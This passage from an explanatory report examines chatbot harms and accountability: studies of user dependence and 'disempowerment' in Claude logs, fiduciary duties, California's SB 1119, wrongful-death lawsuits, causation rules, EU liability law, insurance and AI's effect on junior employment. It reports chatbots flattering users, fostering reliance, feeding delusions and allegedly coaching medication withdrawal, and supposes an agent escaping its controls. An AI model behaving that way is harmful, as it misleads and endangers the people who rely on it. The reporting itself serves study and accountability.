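Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the month, and so did contact with other people, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both. They first measured dependence after a week of use, when some reliance could already have formed. About half the participants had already been using ChatGPT by text several times a week before the trial began.

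The trial was also far too small to study the severe cases in OpenAI's figures. At a rate of 0.07%, an average of 0.7 people in a group of 981 would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. By Lehr's rule of thumb, detecting even a doubling of that rate would take about 34,000 people in each group.

Health records could supply numbers on that scale, with diagnoses made by doctors instead of a company's classifier. A useful study would link each patient's record to the dates and amount of their chatbot use, to check whether symptoms began before the chatbot use. This would require the patient's consent and cooperation between hospitals, which hold the diagnoses, and developers, which hold the usage data. Without the usage data, researchers would have to rely on doctors' notes about chatbots, which would miss most use and favour the dramatic cases.

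Sudden product changes offer another kind of evidence. The philosopher Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, cites work by De Freitas and colleagues on the companion app Replika. After an unannounced update changed how the companions behaved, the share of posts about mental health in a user community rose roughly fivefold. The timing makes the update a plausible cause, although people who post in such a community are probably more attached than most users. The finding also concerns the harm of losing a companion rather than the harm of having one.

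### Inside 1.5 million Claude conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has studied its own logs in more detail. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, where a person ends up with less accurate beliefs, or with judgements or actions that do not fit their own values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured a conversation's potential to have this effect.

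One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical requests. A stronger model then rated the rest for three kinds of potential disempowerment, on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four "amplifying factors", which are not harmful in themselves but may make harm more likely. For reliance, mild meant habitual checking, moderate meant distress or difficulty functioning when the chatbot was unavailable, and severe meant that the user could not get through the day without it. Anthropic published the approximate rates.

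| Pattern | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Moral judgements handed to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Personal decisions handed to the AI | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| *Factor:* vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| *Factor:* emotional attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| *Factor:* reliance | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
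| *Factor:* treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

The boundaries between these levels are less clear than they appear in the table. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation mild would be within one level for all but the severe cases. The researchers describe their results as a broad picture, not a precise measurement.

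Some users also appeared to have acted on what Claude told them. About 1 in 2,100 conversations contained evidence that the user had adopted a false belief, and some of these users had then ended a relationship or confronted supposed conspirators. In about 1 in 5,600, the user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message drafted by Claude that they later regretted. The researchers think both figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret something may never return to tell the chatbot.

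Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This finding, from another company's product, supports OpenAI's diagnosis of the GPT-4o episode because it also suggests that approval is a poor guide to whether a conversation helped the user. Ratings fell below average when users showed regret over an action, but stayed above average among users who had adopted false beliefs, most of whom never realised the beliefs were false.

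The trend is harder to interpret. Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a limited time, so the researchers used over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after the release of two new Claude models. It also rose within high-risk subjects such as relationships, so a change in what people talked about cannot explain the whole increase. But people who rate conversations are not typical users. As the models made fewer basic errors, fewer people may have sent complaints about them, leaving a larger share of personal conversations in the sample. The study cannot separate such explanations from a real increase.

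A rate per conversation is also a poor guide to how many people are affected. Suppose that everyone has 500 conversations a year, and that 1 in 1,300 conversations has severe potential to distort beliefs. If these conversations are spread randomly across users, about 32% of users will have at least one in a year. The same published rate could also arise if fewer than 1% of users were affected, but one in ten of their conversations was like this, or about 50 a year each. A psychiatrist would worry much more about the users in the second case.

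Such a count can also miss accumulative risk, since 300 conversations that a classifier rates as mild or harmless could together leave someone unable to trust their own judgement. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately because of privacy restrictions. Anthropic admits that its safeguards also work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time.

### A duty to look, and the power it gives

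Lange argues that developers are obliged to close this gap. He bases this on the idea of a fiduciary, someone who exercises judgement over another person's interests and must put those interests first, as a trustee does. A developer decides how an assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes, and users cannot check those choices. If the developer designs the assistant to seem attentive and to encourage users to rely on it over months, Lange thinks the developer has in effect undertaken to act for the user, whatever the terms of service say.

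A fiduciary's duty of care includes finding out what competent judgement requires. Someone who reads their own conversations one at a time has little chance of noticing a drift over several months, but the developer could see it in the combined data. Lange concludes that developers have an "obligation to know", and that a developer who could detect such a pattern and does not look has already failed its users, even if it could not have prevented the harm. Applying this standard does not require counting victims. If a court or regulator adopted it, it would also remove the advantage that Meta's case seemed to give to companies that never study their own products. Lange presents it as a moral argument and leaves regulation to others.

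Only developers hold the full record of what people type to their chatbots, so the claim that only they can see slow harm is partly right. But that record doesn't show whether someone has stopped seeing friends, which Fang and colleagues had to ask participants about. People also switch between chatbots, so no single company sees all their use. A duty to know about such harm would therefore have to include surveys and follow-up studies as well as scanning logs.

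Such scanning has the privacy problem that Li and colleagues raised, and Lange himself adds that closer observation gives a developer power over its users. A system that detects growing dependence in effect lists the users who are lonely or doubt their own judgement, and a company that wanted to keep those people talking could use the same list. Anthropic avoided part of this problem by having software group and summarise conversations so that no researcher read an individual's chats, but these protections also prevented the study from following anyone over time. A developer could keep a monthly reliance score for each user and delete the text, though a leaked score might do almost as much damage as a leaked conversation.

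Lange argues that a developer may limit monitoring to protect privacy, but may not choose a design to avoid learning of harm. It is hard for an outsider to establish which reason a developer had, since the two designs could be identical. He would require a developer to document its decisions and submit them to reviewers with no commercial ties to it, who could inspect its data and cost estimates and publish their findings. Reviewers could detect a weak justification more reliably than a bad motive. Lange leaves open how much observation users should have to accept.

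### What California's law would catch

On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as "Adam's Law", which makes part of this duty compulsory in California for products that children use. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version cited reports that chatbots are addictive and cases in which users had harmed or killed themselves, some of which have led to lawsuits. The law's provisions are better suited to addressing self-harm and suicide than addiction.

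Companies that run companion chatbots must have a protocol for conversations about suicide. Mondaq reports that they must also tell parents when a child turns off safety settings and, in certain cases, when a child threatens self-harm. Each duty is triggered by an event that software can recognise at a particular moment, so a child who gradually stops confiding in anyone but the chatbot may never trigger one.

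The yearly risk assessment could cover more. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company has to identify the risks to children and consider how likely harm is. An independent auditor then checks whether the company has complied with the law. The audit reports stay confidential, so the public will not see the evidence behind any particular audit, but from 2028 the state's attorney general will publish an annual report on them. Public prosecutors can enforce the law, and children or their parents can sue. The law therefore provides both the forum and the possible consequences that Bovens requires.

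Whether an assessment detects reliance that develops slowly depends on what counts as harm and how the company measures it. The bill covered severe emotional harm, and the state's chamber of commerce objected in a coalition letter that this was too subjective to audit because children differ so much in resilience and support at home (CalChamber, 2026). The objection is reasonable for individual children, since two auditors could easily disagree about the same child, but it is weaker for groups. A company could give consenting teenagers the same questionnaire on loneliness and dependence every few months and compare those offered different versions of the chatbot, much as Fang and colleagues did with adults. A company that only tested sample replies before release could not detect reliance as it develops, and an auditor who checked only that the paperwork was complete would not notice the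 omission.

Outside researchers might notice slow harm if they had the data. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have required the attorney general to set up a public complaints channel and give qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data. Complaints would probably reveal crises and sudden changes, as they did for GPT-4o. The audit data would help researchers detect slow harm only if companies had measured it.

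A June 2026 version of the bill, as summarized by CalMatters, required an assessment, starting in July 2027, before a company releases a new or "substantially modified" chatbot. OpenAI had expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. A company that expected the same of a similar update could conclude that the update needed no new assessment.

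## Lawsuits, liability rules and insurance when causes cannot be proved

Unlike California's new rules, which apply before a chatbot hurts anyone, liability law applies after the harm, when an injured person or a bereaved family sues. They usually have to prove that the product caused the harm.

In American civil courts, a claimant must show that a product can cause the kind of injury they suffered (general causation) and that it did so in their case (specific causation). They must show that each is more likely than not, which lawyers usually read as a probability above 50%.

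### Why a small rise in risk leaves nobody able to win

Suppose again that a harm affects 1 person in 1,000 each year, and that using AI raises the risk by a tenth. Among a million users, 1,000 would have suffered the harm anyway and another 100 suffer it because of AI. If nothing distinguishes these 1,100 people, the chance that AI caused any one injury is 100 in 1,100, or about 9%. All 1,100 would lose in court, and the developer would pay nothing for the 100 injuries its AI caused.

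The general formula for this share is (R − 1)/R, where R is the risk among users divided by the risk among non-users. The share passes 50% only when R is above 2. If R were 2.1, there would be 2,100 cases, of which AI caused 1,100, or 52%. Every claimant could then win, and the developer would pay for 1,000 injuries it did not cause. A US appeals court applied the same threshold in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* in 1995, when it required evidence that a morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

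The 9% may also be too low. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland pointed out in 1999 that the formula counts only extra cases. A product that brings on someone's breakdown years early has harmed that person without adding to the long-run total. Nobody knows how much counting such cases would raise the figure for chatbots.

### The chatbot cases so far

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots, and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. Lawyers disagree about whether the ruling treated the chatbot as a "product". Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the judge left the question open, while National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court decided that it was one. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI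 chatbot lawsuits 2026* largely reconciles the two accounts by explaining that the judge accepted claims about design features, such as missing age checks, but separated these from the ideas the chatbot expressed. The case then settled, so no court tested whether the chatbot caused the death.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. The distinction matters because strict product liability requires proof of a defect and of causation, but not of carelessness.

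Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations, and that it blocked requests for copyrighted material but did not stop conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI denies liability. In its answer to the complaint, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it questions whether the death can be attributed to any "cause" and blames Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT for at least part of the harm.

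In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped Raine with 11 similar cases, over the Raines' opposition. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases in the original request involved deaths. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 cases by December and that the product question was still in dispute.

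In their request to group the cases, the plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's memory, human-like manner, flattery and constant availability for fostering dependency, and assert that chatbots can cause psychosis. There is little evidence for the second claim, which is one of general causation. Fang and colleagues' trial had no group without a chatbot, and OpenAI's counts of distressed users have no baseline.

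Lawsuits over slower harms may be dismissed before anyone argues about cause. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against the betting company DraftKings. According to Mondaq, the court held that state law required a physical injury. A claim by an AI user who had gradually lost confidence in their own judgement could fail for the same reason.

### What a chat log can prove

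If statistics alone put the probability that the chatbot caused the injury at 9%, a claimant can raise it with evidence about their own case. Before anyone reads the log, the odds that the chatbot was the cause are 100 to 1,000, or 1 to 10. If the log contains something 20 times as likely to appear when the chatbot caused the injury as when it did not, the odds become 20 to 10, a probability of 67%, and the claimant can win. If it is only five times as likely, the probability rises to 33% and the claimant still loses.

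A user's despairing messages are weak evidence by this measure, because someone whose crisis had nothing to do with the chatbot would write them too. Advice from the chatbot that the user then followed is much stronger evidence. For example, the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, alleges that ChatGPT recommended a combination of drugs on the day he took it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).

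The case of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, requires proving more steps. Her parents say that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for stopping her medication over about 25 days and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that, according to the complaint, the level of the drug in her blood after death was a fifth of the lowest therapeutic level. If so, this is evidence independent of the chat log that she had largely or wholly stopped taking it. But the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which Khaama Press' *Parents Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Epilepsy Medication Advice* notes is a recognised complication of the condition. Her parents still have to show that she would probably have lived if she had kept taking the drug. They can draw on decades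 of research into seizures, while no comparable research exists on chatbots and depression.

Other families try to rule out other causes. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, say that a police investigation found no mental illness or family conflict and named long AI-generated discussions of philosophy as a contributing factor in his suicide (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). Such findings help a family's case, though a teenager can be in distress without leaving any record of it. Under California law, the chatbot must be a substantial factor in the harm but need not be the only cause, and the family generally loses if the same harm would have happened without it.

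The same chat log can also raise two separate causal questions. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. ChatGPT had allegedly fed his paranoid delusions. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California court (Fortune, 2025), and his estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss that case as a duplicate. The judge refused in April 2026 because whether the chatbot caused her death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused his suicide (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

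In the lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the chat log matters mainly as evidence of what OpenAI knew. The attacker killed eight people in February 2026. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had closed the attacker's account over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the plaintiffs say that two employees saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI answers that the case did not meet its threshold for notifying police and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. Even the complete log could not show whether calling the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack.

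OpenAI also wants the full record, over 4,000 pages, kept sealed because of the police investigation. The provincial government and the school district want to black out only the sensitive parts. Courts can force larger disclosures. Jones Walker's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) describes a copyright case in which a judge upheld an order in January 2026 that OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymised logs. A sample that size could also show how often a chatbot encourages delusions.

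Governments can avoid much of the difficulty of proving causes by suing over deception, as they did with Meta. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states' main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety.

### Three rules for uncertain causes

Courts have sometimes relaxed the ordinary standard of proof. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court considered DES, a drug that many companies had sold to prevent miscarriage. Some daughters of women who took it later developed cancer, and most could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken. The court let them sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each company had to pay a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it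 could prove it had not made the pills.

Dividing damages by market share would rarely help a chatbot user, whose account records normally show which company's product they used. It fits better when a criminal uses one of several voice-cloning tools to steal $10,000 and nobody can tell which. If three developers supply 50%, 30% and 20% of that market, they would pay $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000. But DES was the same drug whoever made it, while one voice tool may block most fraud and another almost none, so this rule would make the careful developer pay for its rivals' carelessness.

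Market-share liability also doesn't help claimants who can show only a 9% chance that AI caused their injury, because it determines who pays only after a claimant has proved that this type of product was the cause. Courts could help them by awarding damages in proportion to that probability, a rule the legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed for mass exposures in 1984. If each of the 1,100 people in the example lost $1 million, each would receive about $91,000, and the total would be $100 million, equal to the harm that AI caused. Three chatbot developers could divide that bill by the number of users each had, but each would pay for the harm it caused only if their products were equally risky. If the company with half the users caused 80 of the 100 extra injuries, it would pay $50 million for $80 million of harm.

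The 100 people whom AI injured each get only 9% of their loss, and so do the 1,000 whom it did not injure. Applying the rule also requires a reliable estimate of R. Courts have used the rule sparingly. Britain's highest court applied it to asbestos cancers in 2006, but within months Parliament reversed the decision for mesothelioma, so that victims could again recover full compensation from any one responsible employer.

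A third approach is to shift the burden of proof to the defendants. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion and a pellet hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the shot was not his, because otherwise the injured man would have received no compensation. Someone who used three chatbots before a mental breakdown could make a similar argument, although, unlike in *Summers*, it might be unclear whether any of the defendants caused the harm.

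| Rule, applied to 1,100 losses of $1 million each | Each claimant receives | Developers pay in total |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | $0 | $0 |
| Proportional damages | about $91,000 | $100 million |
| Reversed burden, developers can prove that R is 1.1 | $0 | $0 |
| Reversed burden, nobody has usable data | $1 million | $1.1 billion |

The last two rows show the advantage and the danger of reversing the burden of proof. Developers would have a strong reason to measure the harm, since good data could save them $1.1 billion, but without data they would pay 11 times the harm they caused. A developer that escaped liability by proving that R is 1.1 would also have shown that its product injured 100 people. A regulator could use that evidence even if no claimant could.

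### Europe's revised directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, partly shifts the burden of proof. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product, whether installed or accessed over the internet. This largely settles for Europe whether software is a product or a service, a question still being argued in San Francisco. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It covers medically recognised psychological injury as well as death and physical injury, so claimants avoid the obstacle that defeated the DraftKings case. A gradual loss of independent judgement with no diagnosis would still not count.

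A claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive offers help in stages:

- If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets.
- If the company does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
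- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty because of technical or scientific complexity, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows them to be likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by pointing to another cause. The presumptions should help claimants who cannot get evidence held in a developer's systems, such as the Raines or the Wans if they had sued in Europe. They help much less when a claimant's only evidence is a 10% rise in risk, because that implies a 9% probability of a causal link, which is not "likely" in any ordinary sense.

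The rules are more generous to the injured person when several companies contributed to the product. If a defective model is a component of another company's app, that person can claim full compensation from either company and leave the two to divide the cost. This reduces what Bovens called the problem of many hands.

Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. A substantial change to the product can restart the ten- or 25-year period. The evidence may be gone before then, because companies must disclose only what they still have, and developers routinely delete old conversations.

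EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself and has to rely on the older national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people bring fault-based claims, including for harms outside product law, such as discrimination by a hiring system. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect the Parliament and member states to agree.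 Critics had argued that the proposal overlapped with the revised product rules and the EU's AI Act. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on national rules of proof, which differ between countries.

### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

None of these rules helps with a catastrophe so large that the company responsible could never pay for it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm through the kind of failure that could cause a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked. He would not require proof of malice or recklessness, which American courts generally require for punitive damages.

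Suppose a developer releases an agent with a 1 in 100 chance of escaping its controls and doing $10 million of damage, and a 1 in 10 million chance of escaping and doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected cost of the smaller accident is $100,000, and that of the catastrophe is $1 million. Ordinary liability gives the developer a reason to spend only up to $100,000 on prevention, because the catastrophe would bankrupt it. Under Weil's rule, a court would add $100 million in punitive damages after the smaller accident. A 1 in 100 chance of paying that sum has an expected cost of $1 million, the same as the catastrophe. The developer would then have a financial reason to spend up to $1.1 million to prevent both accidents.

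The size of the punitive award depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. If the chance is 1 in a million, the punitive damages should be $1 billion, and if it is 1 in 100 million, they should be $10 million. Weil responds that juries could hear expert estimates, and that regulators face the same uncertainty when they decide how much precaution to require. Leaving the risk out of the award treats it as zero. This is a good reply to people who prefer regulation because they think it avoids guesswork, but a regulator can at least apply one estimate to everyone, while estimates by juries in different states might differ by a factor of a hundred.

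Firms may also be unable to pay. Weil argues that his rule reduces this problem because the charge comes after a survivable accident. He would also require developers to carry enough insurance to cover such awards. If a developer could not find affordable insurance for a system, he would take that as a sign that the developer should not release it.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues that the rule would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process. The US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the $100 million award above is exactly ten times. The paper adds that small harms that share a cause with the catastrophe might be hard to find. A system that behaved well until it could do serious damage would give courts nothing to punish beforehand.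 The paper prefers a government scheme that would cover the largest losses and charge developers according to their risk, but setting accurate charges would require estimating the same unknown probability.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers normally set prices from past losses, and there are few for AI. They also worry about many losses at once. If an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year, and the claims are independent, it expects to pay about $100 million a year and will rarely pay more than $120 million. If all the businesses rely on one model that fails everywhere in one year out of a hundred, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer must pay $10 billion in the year the model fails.

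Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted broader wording that excludes almost any use of AI from several kinds of business policy.

Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI and base the price on tests of the system. Munich Re has offered policies since 2018 that pay out if a model performs worse than an agreed level. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling a liability policy through Lloyd's of London, which it offers after assessing the customer's model. These policies suit faults that tests can measure within the policy year, such as a customer service bot starting to give wrong answers. They work poorly for harms that take ten years to appear, because neither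 the insurer nor the customer can say how often those harms happen.

AI developers' own insurance appears small compared with the possible claims. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. That amount is less than 2% of what Meta agreed to pay the states. OpenAI would have to pay anything above the limit from its own funds.

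Even a well-developed insurance market would not cover the largest risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls literally existential risks "obviously (commercially) uninsurable", since no one would survive to claim a payout. For smaller catastrophes, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses nuclear power as a precedent. American reactor operators must buy private insurance, and if the damages from an accident exceed that coverage, all operators contribute to a shared fund, up to a legal cap. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants, even though none of them can say precisely how likely a meltdown is.

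## Jobs for young workers: measuring AI's share of a change in employment

None of these liability rules helps a graduate who misses out on a job because an employer gave a junior analyst's work to an AI system and never advertised the post. The employer broke no law, and the graduate doesn't know that the job would have existed. A loss like this appears only in employment statistics, mixed with job losses from every other cause.

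The most discussed statistics come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They report that by June 2026 employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in other occupations. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job losses. They do not claim that AI caused the gap.

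### What the payroll records show

The data come from ADP, which provides payroll services to firms with over 26 million US workers. The economists follow a fixed set of those firms from January 2021. Together, these firms have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. Large firms and exposed occupations make up more of this sample than of the US economy.

They rank occupations by exposure using ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. Eloundou's team broke each occupation into tasks and used GPT-4 to judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. A task counts fully if the model alone would be enough, and half if it would need extra software. The ratings therefore measure how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up, whether or not employers use it that way.

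A second ranking uses Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do, and separates tasks they hand over from tasks they work on with it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, and this pattern was weaker the older the workers were. Few rival explanations predict both findings.

The 19% figure compares the change in young workers' employment in more and less exposed occupations. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of young workers fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 at the end. If their number had also grown by 10%, there would have been 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110.

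Some of this gap may reflect young people entering different occupations rather than going without work. For every 100 young workers in the sample in November 2022, about 57 had exposed jobs and 43 had other jobs. By June 2026 those numbers were about 51 and 47, so the total had fallen only to 98. If 5 of the original 57 had moved to other jobs, the gap would have been 18% with no fall in total employment, because each move shrinks one group and enlarges the other. Still, total employment fell among young people while it grew in every older age group.

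The economists also compare more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of any shock that affects all of them equally. For example, a struggling company may stop hiring altogether. If such companies employed many young people in exposed jobs, a gap would open even if AI had no effect. The within-firm comparison was the headline measure in 2025, but the August 2026 update gives priority to the simpler comparison.

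| Version | Data up to | Decline within firms | Shortfall against less exposed peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | 15% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | – |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 7% in the most exposed fifth, 11% in the next | 19% |

Comparing the 2025 headline of 13% with the 2026 headline of 19% overstates the change, since the shortfall on a constant measure grew from 15% to 19%. The within-firm result also became less certain after the economists improved how they match job titles to exposure ratings. When they applied their 2025 sample rules to the new data, they estimated a decline of about 5% in the most exposed fifth, compared with about 11% before, and could not distinguish the new figure from zero. The next most exposed fifth still showed a decline of about 12%. The economists disclose all this, but the within-firm comparison, which removes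 more of the rival causes, now gives the weaker result.

Outsiders cannot rerun the analysis on their own because the payroll records are confidential. They can follow the main results on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which the lab updates every month. ADP helps fund the lab and can review papers to protect confidential information.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

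The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and firms tend to hire less when borrowing costs more. *Looking for the Ladder*, by the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet, criticised the first payroll study, and the Stanford economists credit the pair with suggesting a test of the interest-rate explanation. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Adjusting for that sensitivity leaves the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths at about 18 percentage points, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. But the sensitivity scores come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods, so they may miss the effect of higher rates on office work.

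Over-hiring during the pandemic is a plausible cause of the early decline. Employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020, partly because office jobs survived lockdowns better. It has since fallen by about 30 points, the first 13 of which only reversed the pandemic rise. If over-hiring were the whole explanation, the fall should have stopped around November 2022, when relative employment had returned to its 2018–2019 level, but it continued for more than three years. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference.

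Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the most difference, cutting the 18-point gap to 9. The economists give two possible explanations. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case the adjustment correctly removes a rival cause. But if AI is replacing the textbook knowledge that people acquire at university, adjusting for education wrongly removes part of AI's own effect. The right baseline depends on which explanation is correct, and payroll records contain no direct evidence on that.

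### Remote work, the strongest rival

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that working from home is a better explanation. Juniors need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, and both are harder at a distance, so a firm whose staff work remotely has more reason to hire people who already know the job. They studied 243 million new hires, taken from résumés, and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

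Taken separately, exposure to AI and suitability for remote work each predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. By 2025, that share had fallen about 5 percentage points more in occupations one standard deviation above the average on either measure than in those one standard deviation below. When Lambert and Schindler put both measures in the same equation, to estimate the effect of each while holding the other constant, the effect of remote work remained but that of AI shrank sharply, often becoming indistinguishable from zero.

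The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because both affect largely the same jobs. The rank correlation between occupations' AI exposure and their suitability for remote work is 0.77, with software developers near the top of both rankings and janitors near the bottom. The useful evidence comes from occupations that rank high on one measure and lower on the other. Lawyers and therapists can often work remotely but have relatively low AI exposure, while the reverse is true of bank tellers and receptionists.

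Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same equation on the ADP records and got the opposite result. With both factors included, the link between AI exposure and falling junior hiring grew stronger, and remote work no longer predicted a decline. The conflict may come from the samples or from the definition of "junior", which Lambert and Schindler base on the post and the person's work history, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues base on age. A 40-year-old starting a second career could be junior in the first study but not in the second. Applying both definitions to the same workers would show how much of the conflict they explain.

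Other evidence points towards remote work as the cause. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes research by the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent harm in AI-exposed ones. Researchers at the New York Fed point out that youth unemployment began rising before AI spread widely.

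The two causes may also have worked together. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the Harvard economist David Deming notes that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. He also argues that remote work put routine office tasks into a form that machines could read. Suppose a firm drops ten junior posts because remote work has put their tasks in writing and AI can now do written tasks. If either change had not happened, the firm would have kept all ten. Each cause then accounts for 100% of the loss, so AI's share has no single value.

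### Why graduate unemployment did not jump

If employers are hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, unemployment among new graduates might rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise using data from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in education, using data from June, July and August, when many graduates start looking for work.

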